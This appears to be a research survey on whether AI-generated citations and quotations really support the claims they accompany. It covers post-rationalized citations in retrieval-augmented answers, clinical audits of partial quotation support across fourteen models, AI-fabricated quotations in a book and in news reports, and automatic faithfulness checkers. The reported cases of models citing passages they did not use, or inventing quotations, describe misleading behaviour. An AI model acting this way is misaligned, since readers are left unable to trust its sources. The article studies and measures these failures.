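A citation can support a claim even if the model didn't use the cited passage. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) give the example of a model that answers from memory that Berlin is the capital of Germany and then looks for a document to cite. They call this post-rationalization. The citation is correct if the document says "The capital of Germany is Berlin", even though the answer didn't come from it, and wrong if the document only praises Berlin's nightlife.

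They tested for it with Command R+, a model built to answer questions from documents. They pasted short phrases from its answers, such as "Emperor penguin", into other documents and asked the same questions again. The phrases gave no information that would justify a citation, but the model still cited the altered document in 12% of cases when the document was random, and in 57% when it was relevant to the question but had not been cited before. Because the test was designed to mislead the model, the 57% doesn't measure how often its citations are wrong in normal use.

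Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a much smaller model, and added a comparison without the pasted words. In one case, the model correctly said that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. When they pasted "Heath Ledger plays the" into the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited that summary, although the article about Ledger was still available.

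On two of the three Wikipedia-based question sets, about one citation in seven moved to the altered passage. The rate was 9% on the third set and 3% on questions based on other web pages. These rates are much lower than 57%, but the studies used different models and counting methods. Khan and Bhuyan also tested three versions of the model that other researchers had trained to search for correct answers, and none did clearly better.

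The comparison runs showed that when a model already cites a document, a high count of citations to it after phrases are pasted in is no evidence that the pasting misled the model. Wallat and colleagues had also pasted phrases into documents that the model already cited for something else, and it cited those documents in 55% of cases. In Khan and Bhuyan's version, the model cited such passages somewhere in its answer 79% to 90% of the time, depending on the question set. Without the pasted words it cited them every time, because the test used only passages that it had already cited.

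To check a claim against its source, a reader needs the passage that supports it. How the model arrived at the claim doesn't affect this check. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (2023) points out that if two models write the same sentence, the same passages support it. The moved citations in the Batman test are a problem for readers mainly because they no longer point to good evidence.

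Developers have more reason to find out what the model used, for example to learn whether it reads the documents or relies on memory. The usual method is to remove a passage and see whether the output changes. *ProvenAI* (2026) describes a system that measures a passage's influence separately from whether the answer is correct and whether the citations name the expected documents. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) presents scores for how much each part of a document influenced the response, and suggests that high-scoring parts can serve as citations. But a passage can have little measurable influence even if it contains the answer. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) explains that the model might give the same answer without the passage because of what it already knows.

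Knowing which passage the model used can also help readers when nothing in the source supports a claim. *ContextCite* (2024) gives the case of a model that misreads a fact in its source. A search for supporting passages may find nothing, but a method that traces influence could find the misread fact. For the false claim that the knee drug worked "significantly better", this method might point to "The difference was not statistically significant", and the reader would see the mistake.

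## Do the attached quotations support the claims?

A quotation can match its source word for word and still support only part of the sentence it accompanies. Suppose a summary of the invented knee trial reads, "Pain fell in 61% of patients on the drug, and side effects were mild", and quotes the report's sentence on the percentages. The number is right, but the quotation has nothing about side effects. A reader who sees the number confirmed may assume the rest is correct too.

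### What audits of citations found

Researchers have looked for this problem since AI search tools began to cite web pages. Liu, Zhang and Liang audited four of these tools in 2023 and found that 74.5% of citations supported the sentences they were attached to, but only 51.5% of sentences were fully supported. The rest contained something that a reader couldn't confirm from the cited pages, or had no citation.

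Later audits used other standards, so they don't show whether citations have improved. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe two from medicine in *Verifiable by Construction*. SourceCheckup (2025) used a language model to judge whether the web pages cited in answers to medical questions supported those answers. It judged that half or more of the responses lacked full support, though one unsupported sentence is enough to make a long response fail. VERICITE (2026) used entailment software to check individual sentences, and only a minority of the cited claims followed from their sources. The EBU and BBC used another measure when they found sourcing problems in 31% of news answers.

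These audits mostly tested whether a cited document supports a claim. Checking a short quotation is a harder test, because the quoted words themselves must support the claim.

### Claude Opus 5, stage by stage

Zhang, Chen and colleagues applied this harder test to fourteen language models in September 2026. The models answered 222 questions that nurses and other care staff might ask about heart disease, blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes. GPT-4o mini had written the questions from 74 subsections of four clinical guidelines, three for each subsection. One asked for a fact, one described a patient, and one asked how to discuss the options with a patient.

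Every model received the same guideline sections for a given question, with instructions to write two or three short sentences and put a short word-for-word quotation after each claim. The answers were therefore abstractive, with quotations attached, so their claims could more easily go beyond the evidence than those in a quote-anchored summary.

A sentence in these answers failed if it had no citation, if its quotation didn't match the guideline, or if the quotation didn't support all of it. Claude Opus 5 wrote 658 sentences that contained at least one checkable medical claim. Thirteen had no citation, and the other 645 had quotations. All 1,065 of the model's quotations matched the guideline, apart from trivial differences in formatting. The quotations supported all of the content in 244 sentences, or 37.1% of the 658, part of it in 399, and none of it in two.

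| | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.4 | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences with a checkable claim | 658 | 536 | 345 |
| With a citation | 98.0% | 99.8% | 74.8% |
| With a word-for-word quotation | 98.0% | 98.3% | 56.5% |
| With at least partial support | 97.7% | 98.3% | 47.0% |
| With full support | 37.1% | 75.6% | 24.9% |
| With full support after a search for better passages | 85.1% | 92.7% | 38.6% |

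GPT-5.4 and Opus 5 score almost the same except when the test requires quotations to fully support the claims, where GPT-5.4 scores twice as high. Model size doesn't explain this, since the small GPT-5 mini had the highest score, 78.3%.

Haiku 4.5, also a small model, lost sentences at every stage. It sometimes ended an answer with an uncited recap, and 31% of its quotations didn't match the guidelines. It also often put the content in the quotation and wrote little around it, which is partly why more than half of its 792 sentences didn't count as claims. That style is closer to quote-anchored writing, which the test was not designed to score, so the 24.9% partly measures how well the model followed the required format.

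### What the quotations left out

In one partly supported sentence, Opus 5 advised telling a pregnant patient about low-dose aspirin, "started from 12 weeks' gestation", to reduce the risk of preeclampsia, a complication involving high blood pressure. The quotation included the dose and the purpose but not the starting week. The week may well be correct, but a reader would have to open the guideline to confirm it, which the quotation was meant to make unnecessary.

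Across the fourteen models, the quotations gave partial or no support to 3,145 sentences. In 87% of these, the main problem was that the sentence added a detail that was not in the quotation. In 9%, the sentence made a recommendation stronger, for example by changing "should" to "must", and in 4% it extended the recommendation to more patients. Twelve sentences turned an association into a cause. Of the 7,049 sentences with a matching quotation, only two directly contradicted it.

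The exaggerations are less common than the added details but probably harder to notice. If a sentence adds a week that isn't in the quotation, a careful reader can see that it's missing. Opus 5 also wrote 40 sentences that make a recommendation too strong. The quotations beside these cover the same drug and patients, so the reader has to notice a difference in a single verb.

The quotations supported long sentences less well, as long sentences usually contain more claims. About half of Opus 5's sentences with quotations had 35 words or more, compared with 29% of GPT-5.4's.

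| Length of sentence | Claude Opus 5: full support | GPT-5.4: full support |
|---|---|---|
| Under 25 words | 59.3% | 81.0% |
| 25 to 34 words | 42.6% | 76.4% |
| 35 words or more | 28.1% | 72.1% |

Length explains only about a sixth of the gap. Among sentences with quotations, 38% of Opus 5's and 77% of GPT-5.4's had full support. If Opus 5 had written the same mix of lengths as GPT-5.4 but kept its own success rate at each length, its figure would have been about 45%.

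Opus 5 attached about 285 characters of quotation to each sentence and GPT-5.4 attached about 260, but Opus 5's quotations more often left out one of the sentence's details.

Support was incomplete partly because the instructions asked for a "SHORT verbatim passage". When Zhang, Chen and colleagues asked instead for a passage that "supports EVERY point the claim makes", the share of sentences with full support rose to 54.0% for Opus 5 and 88.2% for GPT-5.4. Quotations across all the models became about 27% longer. A developer could make this change in an afternoon, but almost half of Opus 5's sentences would still lack full support.

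### Evidence the model had read but not quoted

Much of the missing evidence was in the guideline sections the models had been given. A language model searched those sections for the details missing from 345 of Opus 5's sentences and found a passage for 316. Counting these as supported raises the total from 37.1% to 85.1%. The higher figure is less certain because software confirmed only that each new passage was in the guideline, and the model that chose the passage also judged whether it supported the claim.

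Even so, the result suggests that Opus 5 seldom invented what it wrote. Of the 98 sentences that remained, 15 had no quotation or one that supported none of the sentence, and 29 contained a detail that the search couldn't find. The other 54 overstated the guideline in some way, which a longer quotation wouldn't fix, and the search had not tried to repair them.

The recovered passages also show why the 37.1% doesn't mean Opus 5 is worse than the search tools of 2023. Raters in the earlier audit could look for support anywhere on a cited page, while the judge in the clinical study saw only the quotation. The short citations in Slobodkin and colleagues' summaries had the same disadvantage.

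The clinical test was also easy because its questions came from the guidelines, so the answers were known to be there. Questions from real clinics might not have an answer in the documents, and the models could do worse on them.

### How far to trust the judge

DeepSeek V4 Flash, one of the fourteen models tested, judged whether the quotations supported each sentence. It was given the question, the sentence and its quotations, and the majority of three verdicts counted. Two of the study's authors then labelled 70 cases without seeing its answers. One agreed with the model in 91% of cases and the other in 89%, and they agreed with each other in 91%.

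When the two people disagreed with the judge, they were usually more lenient. Both agreed with all 30 of its "fully supported" ratings, but of the 30 cases it had rated partly supported, one person considered four fully supported and the other five. If people disagreed at the same rate about Opus 5's sentences, about 45% to 47% of them would be fully supported. This correction is rough because the 70 cases came from all the models.

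Opus 5's published score of 37.1% is also the lowest of its three runs. With the same settings, it scored 43.4% and 43.2% in the other two, while GPT-5.4 scored between 75.6% and 81.3%.

Two other judges gave different percentages but also found a large gap between Opus 5 and GPT-5.4. GPT-5 mini's verdicts on these two models were close to DeepSeek's overall. Grok 4.3 was stricter, and rated 29.6% of Opus 5's sentences with quotations as fully supported, against 64.1% of GPT-5.4's. The researchers saw no sign that DeepSeek favoured its own answers. The exact percentages depend on the run and the judge, but neither explains a difference this large between the two models.

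### One hundred out of one hundred

An audit of a simpler task found no failures. In *A Registry-Bound LLM Pipeline for Evidence-Grounded Trait Extraction*, Wang (2026) used a language model to collect traits, such as size and temperature needs, from encyclopedia entries on tropical plants, aquatic species and exotic pets. The project produced 5.5 million records, nearly all with a short quotation as evidence. Wang checked 100 of them and judged that every quotation supported the recorded value. With a sample this small, the true rate of support could still be as low as about 96%.

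A trait record has little room for unsupported details, the most common failure in the clinical study, because it holds only one value, and in about 71% of the records that value comes from a fixed list. The model could also leave a value blank, and did so for 37% of the values it considered. The source was easy to quote because another language model had written the entries in short sections on set topics.

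Wang was the only rater and knew how the system worked. The sample left out four safety-related traits, including toxicity to people and pets. Wang accepted all 50 records in a separate check of the two toxicity traits, but was again the only rater.

A physics project helps to separate the two explanations, because it also extracted short facts and its own authors judged them. *TASCopilot* (Jacobson, Purohit and colleagues, 2026) describes a research assistant for neutron scattering, a way of studying materials. A language model extracted facts from 33 papers, usually with a quotation, and two co-authors reviewed many of them. Of 268 facts the model had marked as supported, they accepted 186 (69%) as correct with a sound citation. Another 27 had the right value but a defective citation, such as a quotation the model had reworded or assembled from separate fragments. The other 55 had problems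 such as a value in the wrong field.

Authors can evidently be strict with their own system, and even a short fact can have a poor quotation. But the reviewers had started with facts that software had flagged, which probably lowered the 69%. They then rewrote the instructions to require a short exact quotation for every fact and a separate record for each item. In a random sample of the new output, one co-author accepted 56 of 59 facts, or 95%. The two samples are too different to show how much the new instructions helped, but the second result is close to Wang's.

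Simple values therefore probably explain most of the contrast with the clinical study. Two of that study's authors backed the clinical judge's standard, so having an author as judge does not by itself produce a perfect score. Short sentences don't guarantee one either, since 19% of GPT-5.4's sentences under 25 words lacked full support. A sentence of that length can still contain three or four facts, whereas a trait record contains one. Wang has published the 100 records and ratings, so outside raters could check whether the judging was lenient.

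### Quotations that nobody said

Partial support involves real quotations. In 2026, several publications had the opposite problem and printed words that the person had never said.

The best-known case is *The Future of Truth*, Steven Rosenbaum's book about AI and truth. In May, The New York Times reported that it contained invented and misattributed quotations. The report, which also appeared as the Miami Herald's *Book on Truth in the Age of AI Contains Quotes Made Up*, gives several examples:

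- The technology journalist Kara Swisher "never said" a remark about AI that the book attributed to her.
- Two quotations credited to a book by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett do not appear in it.
- A quotation from the data journalism professor Meredith Broussard was genuine, but it came from a radio interview and not from the book that Rosenbaum named.
- The philosopher Lee McIntyre confirmed the first part of a quotation but not the second, although he said that the ideas agreed with his work.

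Rosenbaum (2026), in *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm*, later said that 26 quotations didn't hold up. He had used AI to organize research, summarize documents and refine language, and he believes that it "fixed" some quotations during editing. The book went through five rounds of editing. He and his editors caught the obvious errors, such as dead links and false reference numbers, but missed some that read smoothly.

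The New York Times had made a similar mistake a few weeks earlier. On 14 April it published a remark attributed to the Canadian opposition leader Pierre Poilievre, which it corrected on 1 May, according to Pixel Envy's *The New York Times Published an A.I.-Fabricated Quote Attributed to Pierre Poilievre*. The editors' note, quoted by the Columbia Journalism Review, described the remark as "an A.I.-generated summary of his views" that the tool had presented as a quotation. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* mentions a third case, in which a reporter covering AI lost his job over invented quotations.

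These cases show that the error happens, even to professionals with editors, but not how often. In *AI in journalism*, Tobitt (2026) keeps a running list of AI mistakes in the press, which can include only those that somebody noticed.

### What an exact-match check can and can't catch

An exact-match check would have exposed most of these quotations. A search of Barrett's book would have found neither of the two credited to it. A search of the book Rosenbaum named would not have found Broussard's words, and an editor could then have looked for the real source. The check would have matched only the genuine half of McIntyre's quotation, not the invented half. It would not have found Poilievre's remark in a transcript of the speech. There may have been no document to search for Swisher's quotation, but the lack of a source is itself a reason to question it.

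The same check is useful at scale. In Wang's project, software rejected about a million of the 10.8 million values the model considered, because the quotation offered as evidence was not in the encyclopedia entry.

The exact-quotation check can't detect partial support because it compares the quotation only with the source, not with the claim. If Opus 5 had written that the patient should start aspirin in the thirtieth week, or that aspirin would certainly prevent preeclampsia, the quotation would still have passed. A model can therefore score 100% for exact quotation and 37.1% for full support in the same test.

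Searching for quotations in the source catches only some defective citations. Jacobson and colleagues had software look for each quotation in the physics papers, and it flagged 19 of the 41 facts whose citations the reviewers had found defective. A quotation the software finds may also be about a different material or field of the record than the one it is cited for.

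## How well can software check a summary?

To check whether a summary's claims agree with its source, software has to compare meanings, not just search for exact matches. Programs that do this, called faithfulness metrics, take a summary and its source and return a score or a verdict. The best current metrics score about 80% against human labels, where guessing would score 50%. When a text has few errors, such a metric finds most of them, but most of its warnings are false alarms.

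### Shared words

The oldest metrics, such as ROUGE, count the words or sequences of words that a summary shares with one that a person wrote. The same count can compare a summary with its source. A fair rewording such as "Chance could easily explain the gap" shares only "the" with the knee trial's "The difference was not statistically significant." As with fuzzy matching, the false version without "not" scores far higher. Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025), in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, give this weakness as the reason researchers developed metrics that measure whether the source supports a summary.

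Counting shared words works better when the errors bring in new material. *Real-World Summarization* (Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood, 2025) studied short promotional blurbs that a model had written from hotel descriptions. In one blurb, a hotel in Dubai had views across the Hudson River. Word overlap with the description correlated with people's judgements at 0.63, close to the 0.67 of the best entailment model. An older entailment model reached only 0.08. Word overlap probably did so well because invented facts usually need words that the description lacks.

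### The best match for each sentence

An entailment model reads two texts and estimates the probability that the first entails the second. Early models learned mostly from pairs of single sentences and often failed on whole documents. Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021), in *SummaC*, therefore split the source and the summary into sentences and scored every pair. For each summary sentence they kept the best score over all the source sentences, and then they averaged:

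> score = (1/*N*) × Σⱼ maxᵢ *E*(*dᵢ*, *sⱼ*)

*N* is the number of sentences in the summary, and *E*(*dᵢ*, *sⱼ*) is the estimated probability that source sentence *i* entails summary sentence *j*. The table applies the formula, with invented scores, to a three-sentence summary of the knee trial.

| Source sentence | "The trial included 400 adults with knee pain." | "The drug worked significantly better than placebo." | "More patients felt sick on the drug." |
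|---|---|---|---|
| 400 adults took the drug or a placebo | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Pain fell in 61% and 55% | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| The difference was not significant | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Nausea was more common on the drug | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.95 |
| Best score | 0.97 | 0.12 | 0.95 |

The average is (0.97 + 0.12 + 0.95) ÷ 3 = 0.68. If the cutoff for a faithful summary is 0.5, this one passes even though its most important sentence is false. Laban and colleagues illustrate their method with a similar case, in which best scores of 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04 average 0.67. The problem is worse in longer summaries, where one false sentence among ten can still leave an average near 0.9.

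A stricter program could use the lowest sentence score instead, here 0.12. But then a single mistake by the entailment model is enough to reject a faithful summary. If the model wrongly rejects one faithful sentence in ten, and its mistakes are independent, only 35% of faithful ten-sentence summaries would pass. The individual sentence scores are more useful to a reader than either overall score, because they show which sentences to check.

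Comparing single sentences also causes trouble when a summary sentence combines two source sentences. "More patients improved on the drug, but the difference was not significant" is correct, yet neither source sentence entails all of it. Programs for long documents reduce this problem by comparing each summary sentence with several short passages. Mujahid and colleagues used this approach to test six metrics on science fiction stories, legal judgments and research papers. They edited the summaries in ways meant to keep them faithful, such as replacing words with synonyms. The scores from all six metrics still changed to some extent. Scores from MiniCheck, which rated extractive summaries highly in an earlier study, changed least, but it had trouble with sentences rephrased as negatives.

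AutoAIS applies the same idea to citations. AIS stands for "Attributable to Identified Sources", the formal name of the "according to" test. The software gives the entailment model only the passages that a sentence cites, rather than searching the whole source. The share of sentences that pass is an automatic estimate of citation coverage. Gao and colleagues scored ChatGPT's citations this way. *Verify with Caution* (Godbole and Jia, 2025) mentions a finding that many AutoAIS errors arise because human raters and the software are given different information. For example, a rater who can see an article's title may know who "he" is, while the software has only the cited paragraph.

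### Questions and claims

Another family of metrics checks summaries by asking questions. One program writes the questions, a second answers each from the summary and again from the source, and a third compares the answers. For the knee trial, the question might be "How many adults took part?", and both answers should be 400. Questions written from the summary can reveal wrong claims, while those written from the source can also reveal omissions. QuestEval, a metric from 2021, used both. If it asked whether the difference was significant, it would find no answer in a summary that gave only the percentages. However, each step can go wrong. The last program might treat "six in ten" and "61%" as different answers, for example. QuestEval was also slow, processing about 23 documents a minute against more than 430 for SummaC on the same hardware.

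Newer metrics often split a summary into claims before checking it. Xie and Ni (2026), in *Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization*, have a language model list up to ten key claims in a news summary, with attention to names, dates, numbers and places. If the model returns nothing usable, the program checks whole sentences instead. Xie and Ni then compare each claim with the article, Wikipedia and the web, so their method tests whether claims are true as well as whether they match the article. FActScore, an earlier metric, reports the share of claims that the evidence supports, so a summary with one false claim in ten scores 90%.

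Claims, like extracted sentences, can lose their meaning out of context and may need the same rewriting. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) collected statements from 14 public test sets and had a language model read each one without its document. They discarded about 42% as ambiguous or impossible to verify, including "This is not considered overpopulation."

### Language models as judges

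The simplest method to set up is to give a language model the source and the summary and ask it to find unsupported content. The verdict depends heavily on the instruction. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, tested seven language-model judges on 900 short answers to questions, which people had labelled as factually correct or not. When told to reject anything the reference answer didn't support, the judges rejected many answers that had only added something true. Most judges came closer to the human labels when told to reject only factual errors. A summary checker needs the first kind of instruction, because it tests whether the summary is faithful to the source rather than whether it is true.

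Judges also differ in how strict they are. On the hotel blurbs, two groups of people marked between 144 and 176 errors in each half of the collection. GPT-4o marked 258 in one half and 298 in the other, while Gemma 3, a smaller model, marked 85 and 93. When Schmidtová and colleagues told the models to be more lenient and showed them a correct blurb, the models marked even more errors. The people weren't a good standard either. Only 24% of them passed both attention checks, and when the travel company's experts reviewed a sample of the marked errors, they found that slightly over half weren't errors.

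Separate entailment models remain useful. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026) tested scoring methods by adding more and more errors to answers and checking whether the scores fell accordingly. Scores from language models acting as judges tracked the errors less closely than those from other methods. One alternative that worked well used a language model to split each answer into sentences and an entailment model to check them.

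In 2026, several companies released a hybrid they call a decision model, which takes a question with a fixed set of answers and returns a probability for each instead of writing text. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) combines two of these with a slower general-purpose model. The two decision models check every claim, and the slower model checks it too unless both give a high probability that the source supports it. The system counts a contradiction only when two of the three models agree. Hobbs and Hinson sell the system, but they have published its verdict on every claim in the test described next.

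### Scores on human-labelled tests

Ordinary accuracy is misleading when errors are rare. One collection of news summaries contains 501 supported entries and 57 unsupported ones, so a program that approved everything would be right 90% of the time. Researchers therefore use balanced accuracy, the average of two rates:

> balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of supported claims that the checker accepts + share of unsupported claims that it catches)

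The program that approved everything would score ½ × (100% + 0%) = 50%.

In 2021 tests on six collections of summaries, FactCC scored 62.8%, QuestEval 69.4% and the better version of SummaC 74.4%. FactCC was an early classifier trained on sentences that software had deliberately altered. AlignScore followed in 2023 and was trained on entailment, question answering and summarization together. These programs are now mainly of historical interest.

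Scores also depend on how hard the examples are. *FaithBench* (2024) collects ten language models' summaries of the articles on which existing detectors had disagreed most. The detectors scored between about 45% and 58%, with Vectara's, whose error rates appeared earlier, at 55.7%. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) describes a judge that scored 84.0% on the same collection. But that judge also saw people's labels for other summaries of the same article, which nobody has for a new document.

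The largest current comparison is LLM-AggreFact, which its maintainers describe in *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*. It combines 11 human-labelled collections of claims paired with documents. In November 2026, GauntletScore had the highest average, 79.51%, but its lead over the next system was far too small to be meaningful. The table gives the scores for the four collections that consist entirely of summaries.

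| Checker | All 11 collections | News (CNN) | One-sentence news | Interviews | Meetings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GauntletScore | 79.5% | 76.5% | 75.0% | 74.7% | 80.4% |
| nimble-v4-max | 79.5% | 67.6% | 78.6% | 73.3% | 82.4% |
| Clef | 79.0% | 67.3% | 75.7% | 75.3% | 81.1% |
| Jev 1.13.0 | 78.7% | 67.2% | 75.5% | 74.5% | 83.7% |

The four systems average only 75% to 77% on summaries, slightly below their headline scores. The CNN column shows the largest differences. Its summaries have several sentences and are usually correct apart from one detail, such as a wrong time or two people swapped. GauntletScore, the highest-scoring checker on this collection, caught 33 of the 57 unsupported summaries, while one of its fast models alone caught 21. Much of the gain came from checking one sentence at a time.

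### How good are the labels?

A checker can't score 100% against labels that are partly wrong, so human agreement limits its score. Researchers often measure agreement with kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Two people who labelled 300 of the answers in Valjakka and colleagues' study reached 0.81, or agreement on roughly nine answers in ten. Agreement in four of the older summary collections ranged from 0.53 to 0.80 on a similar measure. Agreement can be higher when the task is easier. For *LongNovel* (2026), a test based on summaries of long novels, two people compared a flawed summary directly with a sound one, and their agreement was 0.90.

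Seo and colleagues checked the labels of 1,749 statements sampled from the 11 LLM-AggreFact collections and three others. They found that 6.7% had the wrong label and 9.1% were ambiguous. A perfect checker would disagree with all the wrong labels and, if agreement on the ambiguous statements were random, with about half of those, so it would score roughly 89%. The ceiling for LLM-AggreFact may be lower, because the researchers had already removed many unclear statements. The best checkers are thus about ten points or less below a perfect checker's score, rather than twenty points.

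Bad labels can also change how checkers rank. MiniCheck ranked second on the original labels but fifth after Seo and colleagues corrected the errors and removed ambiguous cases. The correction may somewhat favour large language models, because people reviewed only statements where at least one such model disagreed with the label.

Many of the wrong labels approve summaries that contain an unfaithful sentence. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, suspected that people approve a summary when most of it is right, even if the instructions require every sentence to be right. They had five language models rate each sentence separately, then compared the ratings with people's verdicts on whole summaries. On two of the four collections, the verdicts followed the average sentence rating more closely than the lowest one for all five models. On the other two, this was true for three of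 the five. The researchers then reviewed some of the summaries that people had approved but in which all five models had rejected a sentence. Of 78 rejected sentences, 61 were unfaithful.

A metric that averages over sentences can score well on a benchmark because it misses the same false sentence that the human raters missed. A checker that detects that sentence scores lower because it disagrees with the raters.

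Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, found the same kind of error in two collections of news summaries. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash checked every summary, and two of the researchers reviewed up to 100 disputed cases from each collection. In 44 of these cases, both models had reported an error in a summary originally labelled faithful, and the reviewers agreed with the models in 43. With the new labels, the models' ordinary accuracy on the smaller collection rose from 86% and 88% to about 90% and 96%.

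These gains are probably overstated, because the reviewers could see the models' reasons and the words they had marked, which may have swayed them. The reviewers also didn't recheck cases where the models agreed with the original label, though the shared answer could still be wrong. Working separately, the two reviewers agreed on 83% of the disputed cases in one collection and 88% in the other. Human agreement on typical cases would be higher, since these were the hardest summaries.

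### Fifty errors in a thousand sentences

Even a good checker raises many false alarms when errors are rare. Suppose a set of summaries contains 1,000 sentences, 50 of them wrong. A checker flags 80% of the wrong sentences and passes 90% of the correct ones, for a balanced accuracy of 85%. It would flag 40 wrong sentences and 95 correct ones.

| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong sentences | 40 | 10 | 50 |
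| Sound sentences | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Only 40 of the 135 flags (30%) are right. The checker wrongly flags only one sound sentence in ten, but there are 19 times as many sound sentences as wrong ones, so most of its flags fall on sound sentences. If half of the 1,000 sentences were wrong, the same checker would raise 450 flags, and 400 of them would be right.

The flags are still useful. A reader who checked the 135 flagged sentences and judged them all correctly would find 40 errors, compared with about seven in 135 sentences chosen at random. Among the cleared sentences, about one in 87 contains an error, down from one in 20 before the check, though the reader can't tell which ten are wrong.

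The same arithmetic affects published error rates. Someone who counted this checker's flags would report that 13.5% of the sentences were wrong, when the true figure is 5%. Even a fairly accurate automatic detector can therefore produce error rates that are far off, unless someone corrects for its mistakes.

Real checkers also raise many false alarms. RAGTruth, the largest collection in LLM-AggreFact, includes summaries and other texts that models wrote from documents. About 8% of its claims are unsupported. Based on the rates Hobbs and Hinson report, GauntletScore raised about 3,430 flags on this collection, of which about 1,150, or one in three, were right. One of its fast models, used alone, raised about 2,100 flags, and nearly half were right. But it missed 268 of the 1,269 unsupported claims, while the full system missed 117. GauntletScore has the higher balanced accuracy, but someone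 with little time might prefer the fast model because it raises fewer false alarms. Hobbs and Hinson warn that false alarms waste experts' time and teach people to ignore the checker.

Software may be more dependable at identifying claims that people don't need to check. For 20% of the claims in the LLM-AggreFact test, GauntletScore's two fast models confidently agreed that the source supported the claim. The source did support 98.7% of those claims, compared with 78% across the whole test.

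### Warnings and evidence

A flag points the reader to a sentence that might be wrong but doesn't show why. A quotation gives the reader something to compare with the sentence, but every sentence in a well-cited summary has one, so quotations don't show which to check first. Flags would be more useful to a reader with five minutes and a summary of 40 sentences. Once readers have picked a sentence, they need its quotation, which can also show that a flag was a false alarm.

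Flags can also help when a source supports only part of a claim. In Claude Opus 5's advice on aspirin in pregnancy, a program that marked only the words "12 weeks" would direct the reader to the one detail missing from the quotation. But most checkers, unlike ExtEval, don't look for accurate sentences selected in a misleading way. A reader might notice this problem by following a quotation back to its page.

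GauntletScore can produce a report that gives each claim a verdict, a short reason and the passage used to judge it, and marks any reading that a second model did not confirm. Hobbs and Hinson did not test these reports with readers. GenAudit (Krishna, Wallace and colleagues, 2024), an earlier tool, has been tested with people. It shows the source on the left of the screen and the summary on the right. It marks unsupported words in red and suggests replacements in green, which the reader can accept or reject. When the reader points to a summary sentence, the tool highlights the source sentences that bear on it, and a click scrolls the source to them.

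A language model trained on corrected Wikipedia summaries first lists the source sentences relevant to a summary sentence as evidence, then rewrites the summary sentence to remove anything unsupported. The words it removes or replaces are marked in red.

Krishna and colleagues had people check GenAudit's work on eight models' summaries of news articles, medical consultations and Reddit posts. About 4% of the words in the summaries were wrong. GenAudit marked 40% of these, and 95% of the words it marked were wrong. By contrast, the checker in the example above found most errors but raised many false alarms. GenAudit found 55% of the wrong words in the news summaries but only 23% in the Reddit ones. The evidence it cited was more reliable, and was enough to judge 86% of the summary sentences.

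GenAudit flagged more words when it was set to recheck words it had scored with low confidence. It then found about 60% of the wrong words, but only about 40% of the words it marked were wrong. GPT-4, given four examples of the task, found as many errors as the standard version of GenAudit, but only 29% of the words it marked were wrong, and it often rewrote text unnecessarily. Newer models would probably do better.

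To test GenAudit with readers, Krishna and colleagues chose the four best of 23 applicants. Each reader had three minutes to find the errors in a summary of a BBC article. The readers checked 96 summaries in all, half with GenAudit's marks and evidence and half without. They found 79.4% of the errors with the tool and 62.2% without it, a statistically significant difference.

The four readers were unusually good at the task, so the result may not apply to the general public. GPT-3.5 had also inserted extra errors into every summary, because the originals contained too few to measure. When there are more errors, a larger share of flags is correct, so GenAudit's marks were probably more reliable here than they would be in ordinary use. Readers had either both the red marks and the highlighted evidence or neither, so the comparison cannot separate their effects. It also measures only how many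 errors readers found, not whether they accepted false alarms or paid less attention to sentences the tool left unmarked.

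## Do readers catch more errors with the source passage beside the claim?

Readers usually catch more errors when the relevant source passage is beside the claim, if the passage shows what is wrong. In one experiment, links from a summary to its source raised the share of correct answers from 12.5% to 70%, but in another, highlights that tied an answer to its evidence made people worse at spotting wrong answers. Most of these experiments used answers to questions or extracted data, and none used a summary made of quotations.

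### What readers miss on their own

Without help, people notice blatant errors more readily than subtle ones. In *Fakes of Varying Shades*, Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) asked 419 people in the United States to rate the accuracy of answers to general questions from 1 to 5. For each question, GPT-3.5 had written a correct answer, one with a subtle invention and one with a blatant invention. For the colour of the sun seen from space, the three answers were white, pale violet and neon green. Correct answers scored 3.98 on average, subtle inventions 3.29 and blatant ones 2.56.

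About half of the participants also saw a warning that the answers might contain inaccurate information. The warning slightly lowered their ratings of the wrong answers, to 3.13 and 2.30, and left their ratings of the correct ones about the same, at 4.00. Subtle inventions still scored above the middle of the scale.

Ratings don't show how many people caught an error, because an average near 3 could mean that everyone was unsure or that people strongly disagreed. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, recorded what people decided. Their 308 participants answered difficult questions with two possible answers, such as whether lungs or skin contain a higher percentage of water. A fictional assistant called Theta suggested an answer to each. When Theta gave only an answer, participants overruled it 21.8% of the time when it was wrong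 and 32.8% of the time when it was correct.

The choice of questions partly explains these poor results. Kim and colleagues kept only questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study answered correctly. Many participants would therefore probably have chosen the same wrong answer without Theta.

Checkers can also mark correct text as faulty, even with the source in front of them. The crowd workers who checked hotel blurbs for Schmidtová and colleagues had the hotel's description and were encouraged to search it for key words, but 32 of the 60 marks that experts reviewed were false alarms. Two groups checked the same blurbs, and only about a third of what one group marked overlapped with the other group's marks.

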